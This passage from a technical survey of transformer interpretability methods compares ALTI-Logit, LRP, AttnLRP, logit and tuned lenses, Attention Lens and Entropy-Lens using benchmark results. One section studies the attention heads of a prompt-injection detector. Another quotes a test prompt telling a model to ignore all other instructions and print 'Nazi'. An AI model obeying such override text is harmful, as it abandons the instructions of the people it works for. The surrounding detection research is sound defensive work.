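| "Even Danielle also" or "ever" | 3.2 | 0.599 | 0.663 | 0.785 | 0.445 | 0.417 |
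| Verb agreement, Wikipedia, nearest subjects | 8 | 0.333 | 0.389 | 0.432 | 0.558 | 0.641 |
| Verb agreement, Wikipedia, farthest subjects | 16.4 | 0.249 | 0.371 | 0.433 | 0.454 | 0.566 |
| Indirect object | 14.9 | 0.245 | 0.865 | 0.860 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Ferrando and colleagues concluded that their two methods, Logit and ALTI-Logit, consistently matched the evidence better than the baselines, which is true of the averages but not of every test. Gradient size did better on two of the BLiMP sets, and on the one that depends on "even", both methods scored below random. ALTI-Logit outperformed Logit most clearly when the evidence was far from the verb. Logit did better when the evidence was the word just before the prediction, perhaps because ALTI-Logit's tracing moves some of that word's credit to earlier words.

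The first half of the method is also useful without the ALTI shares. In a German-to-English translation model, Ferrando and colleagues matched each English word to the German position that added most to its output logit. Compared with human alignments, these matches had an error rate of 26.0, against 41.4 for vector lengths and 48.6 for attention weights. In a larger multilingual model, the error rate was 27.3 for contributions to output logits and 96.4 for attention weights.

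All these scores measure agreement with what a linguist would call the evidence. A model could choose "has" for some other reason, and a faithful method would then score lower for showing it. There is some sign that the models use the evidence, because in GPT-2 XL the evidence words tended to contribute less when the model preferred the wrong form. But Ferrando and colleagues did not intervene on the models' internals, and they recommend ALTI-Logit as a debugging tool alongside other methods, not as a definitive explanation.

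### A faulty answer key

The Wikipedia scores were wrong. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025) reported in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* that the earlier test had marked the first subject in each sentence as the evidence, even when it belonged to a different verb. For example, in "Critics say the report has", the test would have marked "Critics" as the evidence and penalized a method that correctly chose "report".

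The error made ALTI-Logit look worse than it was. Its score on GPT-2 Small had been about 0.60, but Arras and colleagues measured 0.81. They attribute the difference to the bug, although they also removed ambiguous sentences and scored only those where the model chose the right verb form. Their corrected benchmark has about 28,600 Wikipedia sentences for each model. Each sentence has one to four nouns of the opposite number between the subject and its verb, so a method can't score well by choosing the nearest noun.

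### LRP and AttnLRP

The new benchmark also allowed a comparison with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a method developed for image classifiers in 2015. LRP treats the output logit as "relevance" and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. It divides each neuron's relevance among the neuron's inputs in proportion to what they contributed to its value. For example, if two inputs contributed 8 and 2 to a neuron's value of 10, and the neuron has a relevance of 5, the inputs receive 4 and 1. Apart from bias terms, the total relevance stays the same in every layer, a property known as conservation.

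LRP is hard to apply to transformers because a head multiplies attention weights by values, and there is no obvious way to divide a product's relevance between its factors. In 2022 Ameen Ali and colleagues proposed treating the attention weights as constants, so that all the relevance goes to the values. In 2024 Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced AttnLRP, which gives half of the relevance to the value and half to the attention weight. The attention weight's half then passes back through the head's softmax to the attention logits, and from there to the queries and keys.

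| | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | Constant | Constant | Receive half the relevance |
| Queries and keys | No credit | No credit | Receive credit |
| MLP outputs | Separate terms | Passed back to the inputs | Passed back to the inputs |
| Route to the input tokens | ALTI mixing shares | A rule for each layer | A rule for each layer |

AttnLRP is therefore the only one of the three that credits a token for affecting where a head attends. The "Anna thanked her" example shows how much this can matter. ALTI-Logit and LRP give the three positions the contributions to "warmly" calculated earlier, which were 0.33, 0.98 and −0.09. AttnLRP sends half of each amount to the value, and the other half to the attention weight. Its rule for the softmax is

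R(zⱼ) = zⱼ (R(Aⱼ) − Aⱼ Σₖ R(Aₖ))

where R is relevance, zⱼ is an attention logit and Aⱼ is an attention weight. The attention logits of the three words, which were 2, 1 and 0, receive relevances of −0.48, 0.34 and 0. Half of the −0.48 goes to the key for "Anna". Together with the 0.17 for its value, that gives "Anna" a slightly negative total of −0.07. The change of sign makes sense, because "Anna" takes attention away from "thanked", and blocking it would *raise* the head's total.

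The same example shows two weaknesses in the softmax rule. First, the rule does not conserve relevance, since the attention weights had a total relevance of 0.61 but the attention logits receive a total of −0.14. Arras and colleagues defend this by arguing that a softmax produces positive weights even when all its inputs are zero, so part of its output acts like a bias. Second, adding 1 to all three attention logits would change their relevances to −0.72, 0.68 and −0.10, even though the head's behaviour would stay the same.

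### Different winners on different models

Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to the Llama models and compared the three methods with gradients on the corrected benchmark. They did not adapt ALTI-Logit to BERT, which applies normalisation at a different point in each layer. The table gives mean reciprocal ranks.

| Model | ALTI-Logit | LRP | AttnLRP | Gradient size | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
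| BERT-base | – | 0.637 | 0.705 | 0.718 | 0.149 |
| BERT-large | – | 0.521 | 0.580 | 0.551 | 0.149 |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.808 | 0.706 | 0.634 | 0.551 | 0.360 |
| GPT-2 XL | 0.852 | 0.754 | 0.658 | 0.546 | 0.360 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.623 | 0.533 | 0.814 | 0.366 | 0.326 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.557 | 0.622 | 0.764 | 0.311 | 0.326 |

ALTI-Logit was clearly the best method on GPT-2, and AttnLRP was clearly the best on Llama. Arras and colleagues could not explain the reversal, since the models have mostly similar components. In their sample heat maps for Llama-3.2-1B, ALTI-Logit gave a lot of credit to the special token that marks the beginning of the text, which may explain part of the reversal. It can't explain all of it, because ALTI-Logit also did worse on Llama when they counted how often the subject was among the *two* highest-ranked tokens, a measure that allows one other token to rank above the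 subject. On Llama-3.2-1B, the subject was in the top two in 69% of sentences with ALTI-Logit and 88% with AttnLRP. On GPT-2 Small, the figure for ALTI-Logit was 87%.

A method can also rank tokens well while spreading its credit widely. Across all the models, no method placed more than about 41% of its positive relevance on the subject. LRP reached that figure on GPT-2 XL, and ALTI-Logit's highest share was lower.

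Other researchers have also found that the best method depends on the model. *HiLRP* (2026) compared 14 methods on 10 vision transformers and found that no existing method was reliable across all the model families. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) chose the most faithful LRP rules separately for each model of gene activity, and kept the AttnLRP rule for a model based on Pythia but not for one based on Gemma 2.

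Some of the variation may come from how models represent word order. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out that existing LRP methods, including AttnLRP, give no relevance to positional encodings, the signals that tell a transformer where each token is. GPT-2 adds these signals to the token embeddings, while Llama uses them to rotate queries and keys. Bakish and colleagues added rules that collect the missing relevance. On multiple-choice questions with Llama 3 8B, this raised the score on one perturbation test from 0.365 to 0.377, and positional relevance alone scored 0.374. For next-word prediction, the score improved only from 0.559 to 0.562.

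### Comparison with leave-one-out

The grammar benchmark tests whether a method finds the word that ought to matter. Another test is whether the method's scores match the effect of removing each word. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) masked each token in turn, measured the change in BERT's output logit, and correlated the changes with each method's scores. On the SST sentences, the correlation was 0.22 for AttnLRP and 0.52 for the older LRP, which treats attention weights as constants. On full-length IMDb reviews, the two were almost equal, at 0.25 and 0.26.

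You et al. offer two reasons for AttnLRP's poor match. One is that its rule for products gives different scores depending on the order of multiplication. For example, if the relevance of 2 × 3 × 4 = 24 is split equally at each step, the three numbers receive 6, 6 and 12 when the product is calculated as (2 × 3) × 4, but 12, 6 and 6 when it is calculated as 2 × (3 × 4). Yet setting any one of them to zero would remove the full 24. You et al. built two small image classifiers that computed the same function in different orders. AttnLRP's scores for the two should have been identical, but their correlation was 0.79. This is only indirect evidence about BERT, because the classifiers had no softmax. In an ordinary transformer, the softmax comes between the two multiplications, so their order can't simply be swapped.

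The other reason is the softmax rule, which is a linear approximation around the current attention logits. It can estimate the effect of a small change, but removing a word is a large change. The rule may also distribute relevance when a head attends equally to everything by default, even though no word has influenced the head. You and colleagues switched off the rule in one layer at a time, and the correlation on SST improved most when they did this in the middle and later layers.

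Surprisingly, freezing the attention weights helped, even though masking a word redistributes attention. Apparently, ignoring this effect did less harm in BERT than estimating it badly. The result also conflicts with the grammar benchmark, where AttnLRP beat the older LRP on both BERT models.

Leave-one-out is an imperfect standard because redundant words can hide one another's effects. You et al. also removed words cumulatively, in order of their scores, and compared the effect of starting with the most relevant words with that of starting with the least relevant. On IMDb, leave-one-out's ranking produced a gap of only 3.14, compared with 6.36 for AttnLRP and 6.75 for the older LRP. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore partly reflects the limitations of leave-one-out itself. You et al. did not test ALTI-Logit, which also freezes the attention weights but traces credit back to the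 input differently.

### How much of the output logit reaches the input?

ALTI-Logit's separate MLP terms can account for much of the output logit. Cascone, Fraenza and colleagues (2026), in *How Audio-Visual LLMs Build Their Words*, measured this in three models that caption videos with sound. ALTI-Logit's scores for the input positions covered a median of 12% to 54% of the output logit, depending on the model, and AttnLRP's covered 18% to 33%. Both methods still predicted the effects of blacking out the video or silencing the sound about as well as MALT, the method Cascone and colleagues developed. A method can apparently rank sources well while leaving most of the output logit unassigned.

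MALT also freezes the attention weights, but it traces relevance back through the MLPs at the predicting position and lists the remainder as explicit terms, so the total equals the output logit. In one model, these remaining terms were so large that the other components contributed only 24% of the logit. MALT stops at the first position from which a head reads a value and does not use mixing shares to trace the credit further. If that position holds an earlier word of the caption, the word gets the credit even when the information came from the sound.

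Because the terms add up exactly to the logit, Cascone and colleagues could measure how each source's contribution changed when they removed one source. In the smaller of two Qwen2.5-Omni models, silencing the audio reduced its average contribution to words naming what made a sound by 0.66 logits. The video's contribution rose by 0.69, and the output logit hardly changed. Someone who looked only at the output would have concluded that the audio did not matter for those words, although it had been contributing until the video took its place.

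### The Influence Score: heads instead of tokens

Bouger, Teglia and Loubet Moundi (2026) adapted the ideas behind ALTI-Logit to score attention heads. They studied a classifier based on DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, that detects prompt injections, which are inputs written to manipulate a language model. Its output logits belong to two classes, "injection" and "benign", instead of vocabulary tokens. For head h in layer k, the Influence Score is

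Sₖₕ = Δₖₕ × Cₖₕ × αₖ

Δₖₕ is the head's direct contribution to the difference between the two output logits, so its sign shows which class the head favours. Cₖₕ is the head's share of its layer's attention output, calculated with ALTI's distance rule, and αₖ is the layer's share of the total attention contribution across layers. A head's score is high only if all three values are high.

Because of the multiplication, Influence Scores do not add up to any part of the output logit, whereas ALTI-Logit's contributions add up to the part that comes from attention. The multiplication may also count the size of a head's output twice, because a head with a larger output tends to have both a larger Δ and a larger C.

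Bouger and colleagues tested the score by removing six heads at a time. When they removed the heads that scored highest on correctly detected attacks, the classifier missed 257 more attacks, out of roughly 10,000, and its F1 score fell by 0.014. It missed 161 more when they chose heads by Δ alone, and 117 more when they chose them by C alone. The results for harmless prompts were less favourable. When they removed the six heads that scored highest on correctly classified harmless prompts, the classifier misclassified only 9 more harmless prompts but missed 138 more attacks. Removing heads chosen by Δ alone had a larger effect on F1, 0.015 against 0.009. Bouger and colleagues take these experiments to confirm that the score finds heads with a causal role. The first result supports that, but the second suggests that the score does not reliably show which verdict a head contributes to. The researchers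 report no comparison with six randomly chosen heads, so it is unclear how much of the damage came from removing these heads in particular.

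## Attention Lens: translating a head's output into words

Attention Lens starts from a head and lists the words that best match what the head added to the residual stream. ALTI-Logit and the Influence Score instead start from an output the analyst picks in advance, such as "has" or "injection". Attention Lens builds on two simpler methods, the logit lens and direct logit attribution. In all three, "logit" means an output logit, and none of them can explain why a head attended where it did.

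### The logit lens and direct logit attribution

A transformer normally applies its unembedding matrix only to the final residual stream. In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist also applied it to GPT-2's earlier layers, which gives a ranked list of possible next words at every layer. When the largest GPT-2 model was given "GPT-3, an aut", its top prediction for the rest of the word changed from "oreceptor" to "oregressive" in later layers. The earliest layers often produced nonsense, but the predictions were usually sensible by the middle of the network, and later layers refined them.

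Direct logit attribution applies the unembedding matrix to the output of a single head or MLP, which gives that component's contribution to each output logit. If the normalisation factor is held fixed, the logit lens score for a word after a given layer is the sum of the contributions up to that point, including the original embedding's. For example, if the score for "warmly" rises from 3.0 to 4.2 in one layer, that layer's heads and MLP together added 1.2.

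### Why these readings can mislead

Nostalgebraist pointed out that a network could rotate its vectors at each layer without changing what it computes. The unembedding matrix would then turn the intermediate vectors into gibberish. Residual connections make this less likely because each layer adds to the existing vector instead of replacing it. But the way a model represents information can still drift from layer to layer.

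Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that the logit lens worked poorly on several families of models. In BLOOM and a small OPT model, the lens's top word was often the input word in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens also systematically favoured some words. Averaged over many texts, its word probabilities diverged from the model's own by about 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of a small and a large Pythia model diverged from each other by only 0.0068 bits.

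Their solution, the tuned lens, learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer. These translate the layer's vector h into the form that the final layer uses, and the model's own unembedding matrix W_U does the rest:

tuned lens(h) = W_U norm(Ah + b)

Belrose and colleagues trained A and b to make the lens's prediction match the model's final prediction as closely as possible, without changing the model. The tuned lens was much less biased than the logit lens, and its predictions were closer to the model's.

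However, Anthropic's *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports that when a model works out an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to "skip ahead" to the answer. This is probably because the lens is trained to match the model's final output, not to show the intermediate steps.

Direct logit attribution can also mislead because it measures what a head adds to the residual stream, which later components may remove. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which six third-layer heads together erased about 90% of what one first-layer head had written. On the prompt "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", direct logit attribution indicated that the first-layer head favoured "bottom" over "top". But when they gave that head unrelated text as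 its input, its attribution hardly changed, so the head was not favouring "bottom" because of the prompt. The contributions still add up correctly, because the erasing heads tend to receive opposite ones, but the first head's contribution is misleading on its own.

### A learned map for each head

Sakarvadia, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *Attention Lens*, suspected that the unembedding matrix is poorly suited to individual heads, because the model learns to use it only on the final residual stream. They replaced it with a separate learned matrix L for each head. If a is the head's output at one position, La is a list of about 50,000 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. They trained each matrix to minimise

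KL(softmax(La) ‖ p)

where p is the model's own distribution over next tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two distributions differ and is zero when they are identical. The training text came from Book Corpus, a dataset of books.

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers of 12 heads, so Sakarvadia and colleagues trained 144 lenses. Each has about 38 million parameters, and together they have about 5.5 billion, more than 30 times as many as the model. Training them took roughly 14,400 GPU hours, whereas Belrose and colleagues could train a full set of tuned lenses in under an hour on eight GPUs. One reason for the difference is that a tuned lens reuses the model's unembedding matrix, while each attention lens learns a new one. Belrose and colleagues had tried learning new unembedding matrices, and found that these needed more training and often gave worse predictions.

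Direct logit attribution calculates how much a head itself adds to each output logit, whereas an attention lens is trained to reproduce the model's whole prediction from one head's output. The lens's scores therefore do not measure the head's contribution, and the scores from all 144 lenses do not add up to the output logits.

A lens can therefore supply structure that the head does not have. Suppose a head's output differs between recipes and football reports, but later layers ignore it. The best lens would still translate one output into words that often come next in recipes, such as "minutes", and the other into words from football reports. The head would appear to specialise in cooking and football, even though it never made any of those words more likely. Sakarvadia and colleagues suspected that a better objective would relate a head's output to the model's input instead of its prediction,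 but left this for future work.

### The examples from GPT-2 Small

Sakarvadia and colleagues say that their preliminary findings indicate "highly specialized roles" for attention heads. Their most detailed examples come from head 8 in layer 9. When prompted to complete a sentence about which group the first Black US president belonged to, GPT-2 Small continues with "Ku Klux Klan". The lens's top 50 words for this head include "Confederacy", "Confederate" and "Railroad", which the team suggests could be a reason to investigate the head as a source of racial bias.

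They also asked the model to correct the grammar of "The apple are red". The lens's top outputs for the same head were mostly punctuation and common words such as "and", "a" and "in". When they added an instruction to ignore all other instructions and print "Nazi", the list included "German", "Holocaust" and "Reich". They propose that a lens could help detect malicious prompts this way.

A head that retrieves words related to the current topic would explain these examples at least as well as a head with a special role in racial bias. The second example introduces both a malicious instruction and the word "Nazi", so a harmless sentence about the Nazis might produce the same list, but Sakarvadia and colleagues report no such comparison. The list of common words is also hard to interpret, since a lens trained to predict the next token would probably predict common tokens whenever the head's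 output was uninformative.

Sakarvadia and colleagues also found that the lenses gave "richer interpretations" than the unembedding matrix, but they judged this by inspection. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, that is evidence of plausibility, not faithfulness. They acknowledge that they had trained lenses for only one model and had not yet evaluated them quantitatively.

In *Towards Interpreting Language Models*, Sakarvadia (2024) presents the same lenses alongside an intervention on GPT-2 models. When a question referred to something without naming it, she added the missing information, such as "The Great Barrier Reef", to the output of an attention layer. This often made the correct answer more likely, by up to 424%. Later layers can therefore use such information when a researcher supplies it, but the experiment doesn't test whether a lens correctly decodes what a head has already written.

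### How to test whether the decoded words matter

A good first step would be to measure how much of a reading comes from the lens itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* recommends comparing trained probes with probes trained on random labels or random representations. For Attention Lens, researchers could shuffle the head's outputs among prompts and train a new lens on them. Any words that this lens still ranked highly would reflect general word frequencies. A stricter control would be a lens trained on a random 64-dimensional projection of the residual stream, since each head in GPT-2 Small also works in 64 dimensions. If this control lens produced equally relevant words, the original list would be poor evidence that the head was specialised.

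Even a lens that passed these controls would show only that the head's output contains information about the words. To test whether the model uses that information, we could remove it and let the remaining layers run. Let w be the lens's row of weights for "Confederate", minus its average row, since only differences between scores affect the softmax. We would replace the head's output a with

a′ = a − (a · w / ‖w‖²) w

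and check whether the model's output logits for "Confederate" and related words fell relative to those for unrelated words. We would also need to remove a random direction of the same size for comparison. A specific drop would be good evidence that the decoded content matters. If nothing changed, the result would be ambiguous, because other heads might supply the same information.

Belrose and colleagues ran a comparable test on the tuned lens. They found the directions that most affected the lens and erased them one at a time from a layer of Pythia 410M. Directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Sakarvadia and colleagues planned to evaluate their lenses with the same method.

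*Verbalizable Representations* introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a vector affects the model's present and future words, averaged over many prompts. When Anthropic's researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport, the lens showed "Soccer". They swapped the "Soccer" direction with the "Rugby" direction, and the model answered "Rugby". Across trials with various categories, the substituted word was among the model's top five choices 88% of the time. These swaps are much stronger evidence than a convincing list of words, although they concern the residual stream and not individual heads.

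*Head Pursuit* (2025) describes each head's output as a combination of a few rows of the unembedding matrix, and ranks heads by how much of their output a set of related words can account for. *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026) lists colours, numbers and sentiment among the specialisms it finds. *Head Pursuit* then reverses the sign of the top-ranked heads' outputs to see how the model's behaviour changes. This is a useful check on the choice of heads, but it reverses their whole output, including anything the decoded words leave out.

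### Do intermediate vectors have to make sense?

All these lenses rely on the assumption that intermediate vectors can be sensibly translated into outputs. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, tested a version of this assumption in vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and treat each patch as a token. In a typical image classifier, a separate class token gathers information from the patches, and a final layer turns that token into a logit for each class. Researchers often apply the final layer to the patch tokens as well, a method much like the logit lens. They expect patches that show an elephant to score higher for "elephant" than background patches.

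Schaffer and colleagues call an image "aligned" if the object's patches have a higher average score for the correct class than the background, and "inverted" if the background scores higher. If the two are about equal, the image is "unexplainable". They classified a whole model as aligned if the object scored higher in at least two thirds of images, inverted if it did so in fewer than one third, and unexplainable otherwise. Besides classifiers, they tested contrastive models such as CLIP, which learn to match images with captions. For these, a patch's score was its similarity to a caption such as "a photo of an elephant".

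| Type of model | Aligned | Unexplainable | Inverted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 19 | 2 | 4 |
| Contrastive models | 0 | 0 | 26 |

Almost all the classifiers exceeded 88% accuracy, so the inverted ones were not failures. Schaffer and colleagues also trained hundreds of small vision transformers on synthetic images. The kind of data affected which regime was most likely, but the random seed alone sometimes led models trained on the same data to different regimes.

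They then used a toy transformer with one attention layer to prove that a model can make the best possible predictions in any of the three regimes. A simplified calculation shows the idea. Suppose an elephant's patch contains 6 units of evidence for "elephant" and two background patches contain 1 unit each. The network stores each patch's evidence divided by a constant α, and the attention layer multiplies the stored values by α as it adds them up, so the class token receives a total of 8 whatever the value of α. Every patch receives the same total but also keeps its stored value through the residual stream, so its score is 8 plus that stored value.

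| α | Class token | Elephant patch | Background patch | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 14 | 9 | Aligned |
| −1 | 8 | 2 | 7 | Inverted |
| 100 | 8 | 8.06 | 8.01 | Nearly unexplainable |

According to the theorem, the toy model gives the same optimal output logits for every positive α and every α of −1 or below, so a training loss that depends only on those logits is the same for all these solutions. On average, the patches are aligned when α is positive and inverted when it is negative. The difference between object and background disappears as α becomes very large in either direction. The theorem doesn't predict which regime a real model will reach, and the toy model is very simple, with one-dimensional images that each contain a single object patch.

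The toy model does not show that GPT-2's heads decode backwards. A language model learns to predict the next word at every position, so training fits its unembedding matrix to the final vector at each one, whereas most image classifiers apply their final layer only to the class token during training. A learned lens could also correct an inversion by reversing the sign. But a lens trained on the toy model's patch vectors after the attention layer could learn to label the elephant correctly, even though deleting all of those vectors would not change the model's prediction.

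## Entropy-Lens: measuring how predictions narrow across layers

Attention Lens turns one head's output into a list of words. *Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) instead decodes the whole residual stream after every layer and keeps only the entropy of each decoded prediction, a number that measures how spread out the prediction is. The method uses output logits, not attention weights, and unlike Attention Lens, it needs no training.

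### From a distribution to a profile

At the position where the model is about to generate a token, Ali and colleagues apply the logit lens to the residual stream vector xₗ after each layer l:

pₗ = softmax(W_U norm(xₗ))

They then calculate the Shannon entropy of those probabilities:

Hₗ = −Σᵥ pₗ(v) log pₗ(v)

The sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability, and highest when every token is equally likely. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit, and the maximum for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens is about 15.6 bits. The values from the first layer to the last form the token's entropy profile. (The entropy of a head's attention weights is a different quantity. As *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) points out, a model can be uncertain about the next token while its attention is concentrated on a few positions.)

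Suppose that only four tokens could follow "Anna thanked her". The table shows an early prediction and two ways in which it might sharpen.

| Prediction | warmly | for | again | and | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layer | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2.00 |
| Later layer, first version | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 |
| Later layer, second version | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.36 |

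In the early layer, each token contributes 0.25 × 2 = 0.5 bits. In the first later version, "warmly" contributes 0.70 × 0.51 = 0.36 bits and the other three tokens contribute 0.10 × 3.32 = 0.33 bits each. *Lapras* (2026), a paper on language models for time series, converts entropy into an effective number of candidates by raising 2 to the power of the entropy. By this measure, the effective number of candidates falls from 4 to about 2.6.

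Ali and colleagues chose entropy because it depends only on the tokens' probabilities, not on their order in the vocabulary. Token identification numbers are arbitrary, so their mean or variance would be meaningless. But because entropy ignores which token has which probability, it cannot distinguish the two later versions, although one predicts "warmly" and the other "for".

### Expansion and pruning

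Ali and colleagues interpret a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as more tokens coming into contention, which they call "expansion." They call a fall in entropy "pruning." To check this interpretation, they counted the most probable tokens that together hold 60% of the probability. In the example, this count falls from three to one. In four models, the rank correlation between changes in entropy and changes in this count was between about 0.74 and 0.88.

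The two measures can disagree because entropy includes the long tail of unlikely tokens, which the count leaves out. Suppose two tokens have a probability of 0.5 each. In the next layer, one rises to 0.6 and the remaining 0.4 spreads evenly over 1,000 other tokens. Entropy rises from 1 bit to about 5, but the number of candidates falls from two to one.

Both measures can also rise when the model merely becomes less confident. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) describes neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B that write mostly in directions the unembedding matrix maps almost to zero. They lengthen the residual stream vector without favouring any word. Normalisation then shrinks the rest of the vector, which brings the output logits closer together. For example, halving the logits behind the first later version in the table would change its probabilities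 to 0.47 for "warmly" and 0.18 for each of the others. Entropy would rise to 1.84 bits and the number of candidates from one to two, but the ranking would stay the same. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) reports that removing three such neurons from GPT-2 Medium affected output entropy far more than prediction error.

### What the profiles can distinguish

Ali and colleagues compared the entropy profiles of 12 models from four families. After they stretched the profiles to the same length, models from the same family had similar profiles whatever their size. In GPT models, entropy starts high and falls gradually. In Gemma models, it starts low, rises in the middle layers and falls again before the output. In Llama models, it rises more steeply than in Gemma models and stays high for longer. Ali and colleagues conjecture that the high-entropy phases let a model explore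 more possible continuations.

They then trained classifiers to see what other information the profiles contained. Each classifier gave a new profile the most common label among the labelled profiles closest to it. Most of the scores below are AUCs. An AUC is the probability that a classifier ranks a random member of a class above a random non-member, so 0.5 is chance.

| What the classifier predicted | Models | Score |
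|---|---|---|
| Model family | 12 | F1 0.98 |
| Model size, in four ranges | 12 | F1 0.96 |
| Task type | 6 | AUC 0.95 to 0.98 |
| Output format | 2 | AUC 0.98 and 0.99 |
| Whether an answer was correct | 2 | AUC 0.67 to 0.74 |

For the task test, the models had to continue a children's story, count its words, or identify its subject or main idea. Each task had 800 prompts, a third of which used a story with its words scrambled so that the classifier could not simply rely on the story. For the format test, the models wrote a poem, a scientific piece and a chat log on each of 150 topics.

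These scores show that the profiles contain information about the task and format, but not necessarily that the model computes in a different way for each. The profiles come from the tokens that the model generates, and a word count is a different kind of text from a story. Anyone can tell a poem from a chat log by reading it. In Gemma 2 2B, the entropy of the last layer alone, which is just the model's ordinary uncertainty about its next token, gave an AUC of 0.77 on the task test. The full profile gave 0.90, so the earlier layers did add something. (The model sampled its words at random in this comparison. When it always chose its top word, the full profile scored 0.98.)

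The family score has a different weakness. The random splits appear to have put profiles from the same models in both the training and test sets, in which case the classifier may have learned to recognise 12 individual models rather than their families. The score would be more convincing if the classifier could identify the family of a Llama model it had never seen.

The weakest scores came from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. A Llama model and a Gemma model answered between 51% and 61% of the questions correctly, depending on the wording of the prompt, and their profiles somewhat indicated which answers were wrong. Ali and colleagues compared the classifier with random guessing, but not with the probability each model assigned to its answer, which might have predicted the errors just as well.

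### Skipping the layers that expand or prune

Ali and colleagues also intervened on six Llama and Gemma models by skipping layers, so that a skipped layer's heads and MLP added nothing to the residual stream. For each MMLU question, they skipped between 10% and 50% of the model's layers, starting either with those where entropy rose most or with those where it fell most. They compared the results with skipping layers at random.

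In both Llama models, skipping the single layer with the largest rise in entropy reduced accuracy to chance. Skipping expansion layers also did more damage than skipping pruning layers in three of the four Gemma models. Skipping pruning layers did more damage in the fourth, the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B, and Ali and colleagues do not know why.

The experiment shows that these layers matter, but not that they matter because they expand the set of candidates. Entropy rises steeply in Llama models before it levels off, so the layer with the largest rise is probably early, and every later layer depends on its output. Random skipping controls for the number of layers removed but not for their depth. Skipping a neighbouring layer where entropy barely changes would be a better control.

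### The missing words and the unreliable early layers

An entropy profile doesn't show which tokens are the leading candidates. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, used the tuned lens to track individual tokens through the layers of four models. On multiple-choice questions, the valid options usually reached the top ranks within the first half of the model, and the later layers determined which one ranked first. In Pythia-6.9B, the top option on MMLU kept switching during this second stage. If "A" and "C" exchange probabilities, the entropy stays the same, so the profile can be flat while the model changes its answer.

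Gupta and colleagues checked the two stages with activation patching. While Pythia-6.9B was answering an MMLU question, they replaced the vector at the answer position with one from a run in which it was judging the sentiment of a film review. The model still answered with one of the letters when they did this in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" when they did it in a later one. The depth at which the answer changed matched the tuned lens's estimate in three of the four models, but in Llama3-8B the lens's estimate was too late.

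Average entropy also doesn't show whether a model is becoming certain of the same common word everywhere or of a different word at each position. In *Probing Geometry of Next Token Prediction Using Cumulant Expansion*, Viswanathan and Park (2025) compared the average entropy over all positions in a text with the entropy of the average prediction. The gap between the two measures how much predictions vary between positions. If a model is certain of one word at one position and of another word at the next, the average entropy is 0, but the average prediction has an entropy of 1 bit. In GPT-2 Large, the gap grew with depth on ordinary text but changed much less on shuffled text.

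More basically, the decoded distribution may mean very little in early layers. After the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the tuned lens's top prediction was one of the ten most common tokens more than 75% of the time. The logit lens mostly favoured rarer tokens in early layers and gave the common ones much too little probability. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to a failure of decoding. To test whether the tuned lens had learned its preference for common tokens in training, they trained another version that gave "the" a thousandth of its normal influence, but "the" was still the second most frequent top prediction in the early layers.

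Entropy-Lens uses the logit lens, so the high entropy in the early layers of GPT models might reflect poor decoding rather than a wide choice of words. The low entropy in the early layers of Gemma models might mean that the lens is returning the input word, as Belrose and colleagues found in BLOOM. The logit lens works better on some model families than on others, so some of the differences between family profiles may come from the lens. Recomputing the profiles with a tuned lens would help settle this.

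### TriLens: separate entropies for attention and MLP outputs

The profile also can't show which head, MLP or input token caused a rise or fall, because the residual stream combines the output of every earlier component. In *TriLens*, Yang, Gong and colleagues (2026) partly separated these components. In each layer, they applied the logit lens to the combined output of the attention heads, the output of the MLP, and the residual stream, and recorded the three entropies, which gives 84 numbers for a model with 28 layers.

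Yang and colleagues used these numbers to detect hallucinations, which are fluent answers that are false or unsupported. They trained a small neural network to separate correct from hallucinated answers on four question-answering benchmarks. The table gives the AUCs averaged over the four benchmarks. ICR Probe, an earlier detector, uses one number per layer to describe how the residual stream changes.

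| Model | ICR Probe | Residual stream entropy only | With attention entropy | With MLP entropy | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.825 | 0.874 | 0.914 | 0.902 | 0.927 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.777 | 0.847 | 0.874 | 0.871 | 0.886 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.764 | 0.884 | 0.903 | 0.905 | 0.915 |

TriLens beat all six rival detectors in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. The three entropies together did better than any smaller set in all 12 combinations, so each one adds information. A detector trained on one benchmark worked fairly well on the others, with an average AUC of 0.848. One limitation is that the model reads each answer in a single pass, and the HaluEval benchmark supplies its own hallucinated answers. A model may process a wrong answer it is given differently from one it produces.

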